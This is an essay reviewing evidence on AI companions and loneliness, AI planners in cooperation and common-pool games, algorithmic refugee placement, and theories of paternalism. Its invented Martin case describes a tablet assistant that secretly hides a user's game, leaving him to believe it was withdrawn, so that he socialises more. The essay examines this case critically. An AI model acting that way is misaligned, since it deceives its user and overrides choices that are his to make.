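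*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested personalization with 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had no personal information, another had summaries of earlier sessions, and a third had a profile drawn from a long survey. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, at about the same rate in all three groups. The researchers did not report effects on wellbeing, so the study provides no evidence that personalization makes people happier.

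### What the control group does

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a University of British Columbia press release, describes a trial that compared a chatbot with a human texting partner. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues gave 296 first-semester students one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot instructed to act as a supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. All completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and on day 15.

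Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other, and by about 2% both among those who used the chatbot Sam and among those who wrote one journal sentence a day, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Neither 2% fall was significant. If the researchers had only compared Sam's users with their own earlier scores, the 2% might have looked like a small benefit of the chatbot, but the journal group improved by the same amount.

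Sam did reduce negative mood more than the journal did, and its messages showed more signs of empathy than the students' messages to each other. But students were more likely to return the empathy when they were texting a person. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that a chatbot doesn't let them give it. This is plausible, but the trial didn't separate it from other explanations, such as the possibility of later meeting a fellow student in person. Dunn cautions that students have many chances to meet people, so a chatbot may help an isolated older adult more.

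The most favourable multi-week trial used a weaker comparison. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, studied Flourish, an app whose chatbot talks to users about their mood and then suggests activities, such as complimenting someone. The researchers randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to use the app for six weeks or to carry on as usual on a waitlist.

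By the sixth week, positive mood was 0.33 SD higher in the app group than in the waitlist group. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but faster among students with the app. Their sense of belonging and resilience also improved relative to the waitlist group. The app had no detectable effect on negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress.

A waitlist makes it hard to tell what caused these gains. Students with the app knew that they had received something intended to help them, had a task to do at least twice a week, and regularly reported how much they had used it. Students on the waitlist had none of this. Roughly,

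difference from a waitlist = effect of the app's content + effect of attention, expectation and having something to do.

An active control group gets a different activity that seems about as likely to help, such as the daily sentence in Li's trial. Both groups then receive attention and have something to do, so most of the effect of simply taking part cancels out when they are compared. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out this kind of general effect. They cite students' written comments, 58% of which described better overall wellbeing, but people can be wrong about why they feel better.

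A waitlist is still a reasonable comparison for a university that must choose between the app and nothing. The university need not care much whether the benefit comes from the content or the attention, provided it lasts after the novelty wears off. But if most of the benefit comes from the attention, something cheaper or less intrusive might work as well. An active control can also hide a real benefit if the control itself helps people, as the hobby conversations in the institute's trial may have done.

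The statistics are also fragile. Cachia and colleagues found significant effects on six of their eight main wellbeing outcomes, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a common correction for testing several outcomes at once, would leave none of the eight significant. But if the app did nothing, chance would produce fewer than one significant result in eight on average. Finding six is therefore some evidence of a real effect, although the outcomes overlap, and a cheerful student will probably give better answers on most of them.

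Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and De Freitas, who also led the study of daily loneliness ratings, advises the company and owns shares in it. The team preregistered its hypotheses and published its data, and researchers without a stake in the company ran recruitment at the three sites. These steps reduce the worry about bias, but an independent trial with an active control would reduce it more.

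### Taking the assistant away

Most people use AI for recipes, emails and explanations rather than for company, but they might otherwise have asked a colleague or a sister for that help. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by paying 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity.

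Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, a small effect. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person and reported more social support, and they spent about as much time working as the control group. When the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, they mentioned in 7.7% of their answers turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. General mood and wellbeing did not detectably change.

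This doesn't contradict Li's trial, in which students who talked to Sam ended up about as lonely as those who kept a journal. Talking to Sam added a short conversation to the students' day, whereas Zhao's participants lost a tool they used for many ordinary tasks. A city that wanted to reduce loneliness might therefore need to consider how its assistant answers questions about recipes, as well as how it talks to lonely people. The assistant could sometimes suggest asking a neighbour, although someone who only wants a cooking time may find this irritating.

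The result warrants caution. Everyone knew which group they were in, and people in the fourteen-day group could earn $80 for complying while the others received under $6. By the end, 26% of the control group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. The researchers adjusted for this, but the adjustment works only if the data they collected can account for who left. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, so those who value it most are missing.

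The explanation that AI takes time away from people also doesn't fully account for the results, because the heaviest daily users didn't gain the most from stopping. People who had held accounts for longer did gain more, perhaps because AI had become part of their routines. Two weeks after the trial, loneliness differed between the groups by 0.16 SD, even though ChatGPT's own records, which about half of the participants shared, showed no significant difference in the groups' use by then. New habits of seeing people could explain this, as could the loss of nearly a third of the original participants by that survey.

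In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, people said they were less comfortable asking other people for advice after five days of relationship advice from a chatbot that either had no personal information about them or remembered earlier sessions. People whose chatbot had the survey profile did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the decline might have had another cause, such as spending a week thinking about difficult relationships.

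### People who choose AI companions

Trials rarely include people who already treat a chatbot as a friend or partner. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

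People who used the service mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users (standardized coefficient −0.48). The association was stronger among those who used it intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. People with smaller social networks were also more likely to use it for companionship. These are survey correlations, and they have at least two possible explanations. Confiding in a chatbot may make people unhappy, or unhappy people with nobody else to confide in may turn to a chatbot.

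The survey also found that people who used chatbots more intensively overall had higher wellbeing. Neither this correlation nor the one between companionship use and low wellbeing proves that chatbots caused the difference. Stanford University (2026) summarized the research by saying that users with few offline ties "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots," but a single survey cannot establish that the loneliness came after the chatbot use. Zhang and colleagues also found no evidence that the link between companionship use and low wellbeing was stronger among people with small networks.

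404 Media describes a study by Dunigan Folk and Dunn that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. People whose chatbot use rose tended to be slightly more isolated later, and those who became more isolated tended to use chatbots slightly more later. Folk calls this "suggestive of a negative feedback loop" but warns against calling it a spiral, since a divorce or a move to a new town could cause both changes.

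In a four-week randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025, heavier users were lonelier and socialized less. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of conversation but let them choose how much to talk, so this finding is only a correlation, like those from the surveys.

### A public programme without a control group

Governments have begun to provide AI companions anyway. In 2022, New York State's Office for the Aging started giving older residents ElliQ, a talking tabletop device that starts conversations, suggests activities and reminds them to take their medicine. The following year the agency announced a 95% reduction in loneliness among users, but it did not compare them with similar people who had no device.

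The 95% figure probably means that nearly all the users who answered said the device had helped. It can't be a fall in scores on the UCLA scale, because even a drop from the highest possible score, 80, to the lowest, 20, is only 75%. People given a free device by a friendly caseworker may be reluctant to say it didn't help, and those who disliked it may have returned it before anyone asked. Some who joined at a low point would have felt less lonely later even without the device.

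None of this shows that ElliQ fails. The trials with students are weak evidence about its users, who are often the isolated older people for whom Dunn thinks AI companions might be most valuable. If more people apply than there are devices, the state could choose recipients by lottery, then survey everyone who applied. For a stronger comparison, it could have volunteers phone some of those who missed out.

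## Can an AI improve social integration by deciding who meets whom and who gets what?

ElliQ can keep an isolated person company, but the city's assistant could also introduce her to people or decide whether she gets a seat at the lunch club. The best-controlled evidence on whether software can do this well comes from online games that strangers play for small sums of money. Outside the laboratory, LinkedIn suggests contacts to its members and governments have begun using algorithms to help place refugees, but researchers have judged both mainly by whether people found work.

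### A game with a temptation to defect

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) tested a social planner, a system that observes a group and chooses rules, links or allocations to improve a group outcome. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, put 16 people at a time into a network in which each person had links to some of the others, called neighbours. In each of 15 rounds, every player made a single choice to cooperate or defect, which applied to all their neighbours. A player who cooperated gave up 0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour received 0.10.

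A player with four neighbours therefore pays 0.20 to cooperate, and earns the following in that round:

| Neighbours who cooperate | Earnings from cooperating | Earnings from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 − 0.20 = −0.20 | 0 |

Defecting pays 0.20 more in every row. But if every player has four neighbours, each earns 0.20 a round when they all cooperate and nothing when they all defect.

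After each round, the planner saw the whole network and everyone's latest choice, then suggested links to make or break. Players could accept or refuse.

Training the planner took far more rounds than real groups could play, so the researchers built simulated players and fitted them to the behaviour of people in the comparison groups. Whether a simulated player cooperated depended on its general willingness to cooperate, how many neighbours it had and how many of them were cooperating. Its chance of accepting a suggestion depended on whether the suggestion was to make or break a link, and on whether the other player had just cooperated. The planner started with random suggestions and improved by trial and error over as many as 50 million simulated rounds.

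In the real groups, an average of 69.5% of players cooperated in the first round. With a fixed network, cooperation fell to 42.8% by the last round. It fell to 57.0% when the software suggested changes at random, and to 61.2% when it followed a hand-written rule that clustered cooperators and separated them from defectors. With the trained planner, it rose to 77.7%, about 35 points higher than with a fixed network. Some of that advantage probably comes from being able to change partners at all, since cooperation was 14 points higher with random suggestions than with a fixed network.

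The planner almost always suggested links between cooperators and always suggested breaking links between defectors. Early in the game it also suggested many links between defectors and cooperators, and later it suggested cutting more of these. Defectors typically ended up with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators, while cooperators had many neighbours of both kinds.

Earlier researchers had assumed that defectors start cooperating when defecting stops paying, but under this planner defectors' average earnings never fell below those of cooperators. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness or conformity may explain why people cooperated anyway. Groups earned more under the planner than in the comparison conditions, and inequality was low, but cooperators still bore the cost of getting defectors to cooperate. In the city's lunch club, the same approach would mean seating the kindest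 members next to the most difficult ones.

The researchers also checked whether the strategy needed a neural network. They wrote a short rule that used only the players' choices and the round number. When applied to a link between a cooperator and a defector, for example, the rule suggested breaking it with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. This rule raised cooperation about as much as the neural network had. Two other planners, which gave groups dense networks regardless of who was cooperating, made cooperation decline.

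The researchers did not tell players how many rounds there would be, because people may defect when they know the game is about to end. The planner's suggestions also came without reasons, although McKee and colleagues think a language model could explain such a policy to a group. A defector could refuse any suggested link, but this gave him no say over the plan as a whole, and he couldn't tell from a suggestion that the planner was surrounding defectors with cooperators.

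### Cutting people off or bringing them in

In almost the same game, much simpler software had already raised cooperation by encouraging people to drop defectors. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, linked each of 16 players to one bot, which always cooperated and offered that player chances to change links with other people. When the bots offered chances to break links with defectors, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. When the bots offered only new links to cooperators, cooperation fell from 69.9% to 31.7%, no better than without bots (65.1% to 36.4%).

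The second result is compatible with McKee's. Those bots also brought defectors and cooperators together, but they only added links, whereas McKee's planner kept defectors' neighbourhoods small and cut more of their links as the game went on. Each extra neighbour makes cooperation more expensive, and Shirado and Christakis found that people with more neighbours were less likely to cooperate unless enough of those neighbours were cooperating. Timing seems to matter too. In a second experiment, they used a single bot that first helped people to leave defectors and offered new links once all their neighbours were cooperating. It also raised cooperation, even though it offered new links more than half the time.

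Most of these players did not know there were bots. In one extra condition, the researchers told players which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them, and helping people leave defectors still worked. A city that wanted to keep its assistant's matchmaking secret could not simply assume that telling people about it would stop it from working.

Deciding who counts as a defector would be harder in the city than in the game, where a defector is someone who declines to pay a small cost. A resident who never returns an invitation may be ill, poor or shy, and an assistant that advised his neighbours to drop him would isolate someone it was supposed to help. McKee's approach is kinder to him. But neither experiment shows that anyone made a friend, since the players were anonymous and the researchers measured cooperation rather than friendship.

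### Sharing out a common pool

A different problem for an assistant that hands out money or places is that people may take what they receive and put nothing back. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, using groups of four players and a pool of 200 units. In each of 40 rounds, a manager divided the pool among the players, who kept what they liked and returned the rest. The returned units grew by 40%, up to a maximum pool of 200. If everyone kept no more than about 29% of what they received, the pool would last indefinitely, since 0.71 × 1.4 is roughly 1.

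Two obvious rules failed. When the manager gave everyone an equal share, players could keep everything without any immediate loss, and the pool usually collapsed. When it gave shares in proportion to what each player had last returned, anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, and so could never return anything again. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted to the end, but none still had all four players taking part.

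The researchers then trained a planner on virtual players, which were neural networks that imitated how people had played in 537 earlier games. They trained it to maximize the total amount that players kept over the whole game. With real people, that total was about 150% higher than under proportional shares. Inequality was also lower, although the planner was not trained to reduce it. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2, compared with nearly 0.4 under proportional shares. The planner typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

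Koster and colleagues turned this into a rule that they could explain to players:

player's share = *w* × (pool ÷ 4) + (1 − *w*) × pool × (player's last return ÷ everyone's last returns), where *w* = (pool ÷ 200)²².

The number *w* is the fraction of the pool that the manager shares equally. It is 1 when the pool is full, about a third at 190 units, a tenth at 180 and almost nothing at 150. Players who return nothing therefore get very little until the others have rebuilt the pool, and then they get enough to start again.

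The rule earned players about as much as the planner did, with less inequality. A new version of the planner, trained further on human games, earned players more in total than the rule did but again divided the money less equally. Even so, players rated the rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again.

This suggests that people may turn down a more productive planner for one they understand, so a city has a practical reason to look for a simple rule in what its software has learned. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the rule divided the money more equally and its players read a plain description of how it worked. The researchers gave the planner's players an "intentionally less informative" message that stated only its aim. Withholding the description from half of the rule's players would show how much of the rule's popularity came from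 the description.

A planner can be popular without being legitimate, that is, entitled to make the decision. The players never chose their manager or its target, and could only rate the manager afterwards. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews a broader field in which researchers use neural networks to design rules for auctions, taxes and shared resources. Some of the planners it describes learned to redistribute money in ways that win players' votes, which gives the players some influence over the result.

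Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that opaque algorithms could unintentionally damage human relationships, and they compare this with the polarized opinions on social media. Another weakness is the planners' reliance on simulated people. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the common-pool method to networks of overlapping pools and again reduced the learned policy to simpler rules, but tested it only in simulation. Koster's virtual players predicted real behaviour remarkably well, but in a game where people could only choose how much to return, and residents of a city have more options. In one tax simulation in the review, the artificial workers learned to shift income between years to reduce their tax. Similarly, if a lunch club gave seats to people who reported having no visitors, some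 applicants would stop mentioning their visitors.

### Suggested contacts on LinkedIn

LinkedIn has changed real networks on a much larger scale. According to Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*, its engineers repeatedly adjusted the software behind "People You May Know", the site's list of suggested contacts, which gave some randomly chosen members more suggestions of close contacts and others more of distant ones. Members had joined to use the site, not to take part in a study of their careers, so it is doubtful that they meaningfully consented.

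Sinan Aral and his colleagues, some of whom worked for LinkedIn, later analysed these experiments, which covered more than 20 million people who formed about 2 billion new links. They tested an old theory that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work, because close friends mostly know about the same jobs as you do. Ambitious people may both collect acquaintances and change jobs often, so the researchers used only the differences in people's networks that came from being randomly assigned different versions of the software.

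The experiments broadly supported the theory. Weaker ties did more to help people change jobs, although earlier studies of existing networks had suggested that close ties were more valuable. The most useful new contacts had a moderate number of connections in common with the member. When the researchers instead measured closeness by the number of messages exchanged, the contacts people messaged least were the most useful. Close ties worked better in less digital industries.

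Software that suggests contacts can therefore affect people's working lives. But the researchers credited a contact with a job if the member later joined a company where that contact already worked, which doesn't prove that the contact helped. A job that one member got might otherwise have gone to someone else, so the results don't show that more people were in work overall. The results are also little help to the city in understanding loneliness, because someone you rarely write to may be an excellent source of job news without making you less lonely.

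### Placing refugees

Governments often decide where refugees live, and the first location can affect whether they find work. Researchers at the Immigration Policy Lab, at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, developed an algorithm called GeoMatch to improve these placements. It uses records of earlier refugees to predict each newcomer's chance of employment in each location. It then looks for the assignment with the best overall results, within limits such as how many people each location can take.

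The predicted gains are large. Immigration Policy Lab (2019) reports that researchers trained the algorithm on data from more than 30,000 refugees in the United States, then used it to choose placements for people who had arrived at the end of 2016. With those placements, the median refugee's predicted chance of finding work was more than double the actual rate. In a similar test with Swiss data, the predicted employment rate was 26%, compared with an actual rate of 15%. Quartz breaks down the Swiss results by canton, or state. The predicted rate is higher than the actual rate in 20 of the 25 cantons listed, but in Zurich it falls from 15% to 7%. That need not mean that any refugee is worse off, because the algorithm would have sent different people to Zurich, but the canton might still object.

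These are predictions about people who never lived in the places the algorithm chose for them, and choosing the place with the highest prediction tends to overstate the gain. Suppose that a refugee has the same 15% chance of finding work in all 26 cantons, and that the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 26 independent predictions will then be about 25% on average. If the same model both chose the canton and estimated the benefit, the estimated gain would be about 10 points when the true gain was zero. The real models may be much more accurate, and limits on places stop them from always choosing the top canton, but the possible overestimate is a good reason to wait for a trial. The gains could also be smaller than predicted if the job market changed, or if the algorithm sent so many people with similar skills to one town that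 they competed for the same few jobs. *A Data-Driven Approach to Refugee Integration*, from J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, treats the gains as potential ones that pilot programmes need to confirm.

Switzerland began such a trial in 2020, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Swissinfo reported that the algorithm was planned to place 1,000 asylum seekers, while officials would distribute a control group of another 1,000 at random under the usual quotas. At this size, and with 15% employment in the control group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5 percentage points, and would probably miss a gain of 2 points. Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch* reports that the pilot has placed more than 1,000 families, but that the outcomes are "not yet ready to be analyzed" because the algorithm aims to improve employment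 over three years. An American resettlement agency has used the tool since 2023, before the Swiss results were available.

Even a clear success would be a gain in employment, which doesn't always bring social integration. Suppose the algorithm sends a refugee who is a nurse to a town with a large meat-packing plant. She finds work there within a month, beside people she can't talk to, and never requalifies as a nurse. An official database would record her placement as a complete success. GeoMatch's developers have a practical reason for using employment, because some governments already hold the data, whereas learning about refugees' friendships would require a survey.

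The algorithm also learns from how employers have behaved. If employers in one canton have refused to hire Eritreans, it will predict poor results for Eritreans there and send them elsewhere. This may well be best for each of them, but it also means that the canton's employers will meet fewer Eritreans and have less reason to change.

### Paternalism or rationing?

When a government decides where someone will live, it interferes with that person's liberty, whether it uses an algorithm or not. Whether the placement is also paternalistic depends on the reason for it. Take two invented refugees, Amina and Yusuf, and one free place in each of two cantons. The percentages are their predicted chances of finding work:

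| | Bern | Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Amina | 60% | 50% |
| Yusuf | 50% | 10% |

Amina has a better chance than Yusuf in both cantons, and her own chance is higher in Bern. But if she goes there, Yusuf has to go to Zurich, and their average chance is 35%. If they swap, the average is 50%. The algorithm therefore sends Amina to Zurich, which lowers her chance by 10 percentage points and raises Yusuf's by 40. She can object that this is unfair to her, but not that it is paternalistic, because the official has put her in Zurich for Yusuf's sake.

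Now suppose that both cantons have plenty of room and Yusuf asks for Zurich, where his brother lives. An official who sends him to Bern because a job would be better for him is acting paternalistically. If Yusuf mainly wants to work and has misjudged his chances, this is means paternalism. If he knows the figures and would rather be near his brother, the official is replacing his goal with another one. If the official sends him to Bern to save money on benefits, the decision isn't paternalistic, but it needs a justification other than Yusuf's own good. When an official has several of these motives, a useful test for paternalism is whether the official would still refuse the request if nobody else needed the place and it cost the public nothing.

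Swiss officials already assigned asylum seekers to cantons at random, so the algorithm doesn't take any choice away from the asylum seekers. But unlike a lottery, it involves a judgment about what is good for them. McKee's players could also refuse the planner's suggestions themselves, whereas GeoMatch gives its recommendations to placement officers.

The simplest way to include refugees' own preferences is to treat some of them, such as living near close family, as requirements that the algorithm has to meet. Officials could also ask people to rank the locations, but people may misreport their preferences if that gets them a better place. For example, if a system gave Zurich to whoever claimed to want it most, everyone who liked Zurich would have a reason to exaggerate. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this kind of misreporting as a central problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics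 that studies how to write rules for people who act in their own interest.

In *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (2022), Avidit Acharya, Kirk Bansak and Jens Hainmueller propose a way round this. The government first sets a minimum for the average predicted chance of employment. Refugees then take turns, and each gets their favourite remaining place that still allows the group to reach the minimum. Nobody gains by lying about their ranking. Suppose Amina and Yusuf both prefer Bern, each canton again has one place, and Amina goes first. If the minimum is 30%, she gets Bern, because the resulting average is 35%, but if the minimum is 45%, she has to go to Zurich.

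Someone still has to choose the minimum, which determines how much predicted employment the government will give up so that people can live where they want. The method also relies on refugees knowing about the cantons they rank, and a person who arrived last week may never have heard of most of them. Officials could show her the predictions for each canton, and how uncertain they are, before she decides. If she then ranked Zurich first, a soft paternalist would have no further reason to overrule her, though she might still not get it if somebody else needed the place.

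## When is it wrong to override people for their own good?

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone may go further than soft paternalism allows, and whether gentler steering can also wrong people. Their positions are easiest to compare on a single case.

Martin, an invented resident of the city, is 58 and lives alone. He spends three hours every evening on his favourite computer game, in which he runs a small railway by himself. He has told the assistant that manages the apps on his tablet that he is lonely. The assistant predicts that he would be happier with more company, so it removes the game from his home screen and search results without telling him. He could still find the game by digging through the settings, but he assumes the publisher has withdrawn it. With nothing to do in the evenings, he tries the chess club. Three months later, his score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale has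 fallen from 52 to 44, he has two new friends and he doesn't miss the game.

The intervention succeeded. If the assistant wronged Martin, it wasn't by making him lonelier or less happy.

### Mill's three arguments

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may use compulsion against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. Mill didn't want people to be indifferent to one another, and he thought they could press advice even on someone who hadn't asked for it. He would have let the assistant remind Martin every evening that the chess club was meeting, but not decide for him whether to go.

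Mill's best-known argument is that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and care more about how their lives go. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false. Even true ones are easy to misapply to a person whose circumstances the outsider doesn't know.

A well-informed AI would weaken this argument considerably. A law against long evenings of gaming would rely on assumptions about people in general, but the assistant has records of Martin's play, his messages and his earlier loneliness scores, and can compare him with thousands of similar people. It may well predict better than he can how he would feel after a month at the club. But it doesn't know what he has never expressed. If he learned the game from a brother who has since died, the records might show only three hours of play. Even with better data, the city and its software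 supplier would still have less at stake in how Martin's life goes than he does.

Mill also argued that people develop perception, judgment and self-control by making choices, because these powers "are improved only by being used." He conceded that someone might be guided along a good path without using them, but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. This argument holds however much the AI knows, and it may even get stronger as the assistant becomes more reliable, because Martin then has less reason to think for himself.

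But it doesn't always favour leaving people alone. Martin never decided to change his evenings, but he has since had to get on with strangers and work out which of them he likes. That may have exercised his judgment more than another winter of railway timetables would have.

Mill's remaining argument is that everyone learns from varied ways of living, which he called "experiments of living". Imagine a resident who wants to hold weekly dinners at which nobody speaks. There is a 10% chance that they will raise her life satisfaction by 2 points and a 90% chance that they will lower it by half a point. Her expected change is

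(0.1 × 2) − (0.9 × 0.5) = −0.25.

An assistant that cared only about her would talk her out of the silent dinners, and it would be right about her interests. But the dinners have a 0.1 chance of working, and if they do, 1,000 other people will copy them and gain 2 points each, so the expected gain to others is 0.1 × 1,000 × 2 = 200 points. If the assistant gave everyone advice that served their own interests equally well, nobody would find out whether silent dinners work. Knowing more about people's pasts would help the assistant only a little, because there is no data on these dinners until someone tries them.

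This argument is weaker in Martin's case. People have played games alone for a long time, so the city will learn very little from one more evening of it. The argument also justifies his freedom mainly by its benefit to other people, and they could learn just as much if the assistant left a random tenth of residents alone and steered the rest.

### Objections that survive success

Mill defended liberty mostly by pointing to its good effects. Other philosophers have raised non-consequentialist objections to paternalism, arguing that overriding people can wrong them whatever the effects.

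Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Self* (1986) that competent adults are sovereign over their own lives, much as a nation is sovereign over its territory. A government that sends soldiers across a border to repair its neighbour's dam violates the neighbour's sovereignty, even if the repairs are good. Martin's sovereignty covers his evenings and his tablet, so Feinberg would object to hiding the game despite the two new friends. He held that no interference with personal sovereignty is trivial and that sovereignty can't be weighed against benefits. He could still consider locking a front door much worse than hiding an icon, but he couldn't excuse hiding the icon on the ground that it did a lot of good for very little trouble.

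Feinberg allowed interference with choices that are not voluntary enough, so he might have allowed it with compulsive play. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) objects that Feinberg describes involuntary action so broadly that it includes people who act willingly but aren't thinking clearly. If playing out of habit when tired counts as involuntary, sovereignty protects little of ordinary life, but otherwise it protects many choices that people go on to regret.

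In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), Seana Shiffrin argues that paternalism is wrong because the paternalist substitutes her own judgment for another person's on a matter that is legitimately his to control, believing hers to be better. She need not restrict his liberty or even aim at his welfare. If the assistant redirected Martin's donation from a cats' home to a hospital because it judged that the hospital would do more good, Shiffrin could call this paternalistic even though the assistant didn't do it for Martin's sake.

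Her objection still holds even though the chess club was a success. The assistant may have judged better, but the decision was still Martin's. A surgeon usually knows more than her patient about whether to operate, but she still has to ask him. It is harder to say which matters are Martin's to control. The order of games in a public library's app is probably up to the library, but the order on Martin's own tablet is up to him.

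Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), objects to the attitude behind paternalism. He argues that a paternalist tries to promote someone's good because she doubts that he can manage the matter well himself, even with the relevant information. She therefore treats a competent adult as if he lacked the capacity to form and pursue his own plans. Even if the intervention worked, Martin can object that the assistant treated him the way a father treats his son when he hides a game to get him to go outside.

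But the doubt about Martin may have been justified, since he had long wanted company and yet stayed at home every evening. Conly argues that it isn't disrespectful to judge people's abilities accurately and act accordingly. Quong can reply that someone may be bad at arranging his evenings and still be entitled to arrange them. He also treats paternalism as only presumptively wrong, so a large enough benefit could outweigh the insult. That makes his view more plausible in emergencies, but Quong still has a strong objection here because the assistant could have asked Martin first.

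Shiffrin and Quong both define paternalism partly by what the paternalist thinks. If the assistant learned by trial and error that hiding games reduces loneliness, perhaps nobody ever formed a low opinion of Martin's judgment. To call this paternalism, Shiffrin and Quong would then need something like Kühler's approach, which treats software as if it had beliefs. Feinberg's objection applies regardless of what anyone thought, because the assistant has interfered in a decision that belongs to Martin.

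### The case for intervening

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein begin *Nudge* (2008) with a school cafeteria where the position of the food affects what the children take. The director can arrange the food to improve the children's health, arrange it at random or put the most profitable dishes first, but she has to arrange it somehow. Thaler and Sunstein argue that if some influence is unavoidable, it may as well be helpful.

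The same goes for Martin's home screen. If the assistant sorted his apps by hours of use, the railway app would always come first and his habit would reinforce itself. So objecting that the assistant influences him isn't enough.

But a designer doesn't have to choose the order for Martin's own good. The assistant could list his apps alphabetically or let him arrange them. The order would still affect what he plays, but it wouldn't reflect anyone else's opinion about how he should live, which is what matters to Shiffrin and Quong. Sunstein accepts that paternalism is sometimes optional, but argues that the usual objections to it in those cases depend on empirical assumptions that may not hold, such as that officials make the same mistakes as everyone else.

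The assistant didn't have to hide the game. Thaler and Sunstein also hold that a government shouldn't adopt a policy it would be unwilling to defend in public. The assistant's plan fails this test because it worked only as long as Martin believed the publisher had withdrawn the game.

Conly objects to nudges because they manipulate people instead of respecting their reasoning, yet still leave them free to ruin their lives. She prefers open coercion. If a man is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it's a sports drink, and he won't believe your warning, hardly anyone would object to your pulling his arm away. Conly argues that many ordinary choices are similar, because people can know a fact without grasping it vividly enough to act on it. Smokers typically know the risks and wish they had never started. She would ban cigarettes, since about 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote,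 despite public education and high prices.

Conly limits the coercion she defends. The government has to promote people's own goals, not goals it considers better, and the benefits must exceed the harms, which include resentment, punishment and lost privacy. She admits that lawmakers have the same biases as everyone else, but thinks people judge a temptation better when they aren't facing it themselves. She answers Mill's argument about development by saying that people who make good decisions under guidance get better at making them, and that people who don't have to study food additives have more attention left for choices they care about.

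Her argument applies to Martin if he wants company more than he wants the railway but acts against that goal every evening. Even then, it supports an open rule rather than a secret trick. Such a rule might well fail her own cost-benefit test, because it would also annoy many contented players, and spending an evening alone is much less harmful than drinking antifreeze.

Conly rejects arranged marriages and assigned careers, partly because nobody can predict which couples will be happy or who will enjoy which job. An AI that could predict these things would remove that reason. She could still object that people would be distressed when the state held them back, but a large enough benefit could outweigh that distress. Her limits on paternalism therefore get weaker as prediction improves, which should worry anyone who accepts her view because of those limits.

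### Sunstein's presumption

Sunstein's own position is more cautious. He proposes that outsiders should presume each of us to be the best judge of what will promote our own wellbeing, to the extent that we are adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases. Those biases include present bias, which is giving too little weight to the future. To apply the presumption, he asks what people choose when they:

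- have the relevant information;
- make an active choice instead of keeping a default;
- are free of biases such as present bias and excessive optimism;
- pay attention to everything that matters.

The assistant could have tried this by asking Martin on a Sunday afternoon to plan his week, with the club's programme in front of him. If he still gave all seven evenings to the railway, the presumption would protect his choice. Sunstein would set the presumption aside given strong evidence that a choice makes someone's life go badly, but he urges great caution because reasonable people care about different things.

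In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), Sunstein argues that the best policy depends on who is making mistakes. Nudges often do better than coercion when people differ, but the case for coercion is stronger when all or most of them err. In an invented example of people who differ, 100 people play alone every evening. If they stopped, 60 would each gain 2 points of life satisfaction and the other 40 would each lose 2, so forcing everyone to stop would harm 40 people.

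| Policy | Stop and gain | Stop and lose | Net gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Well-aimed nudge | 30 | 4 | 52 |
| Badly aimed nudge | 6 | 20 | −28 |

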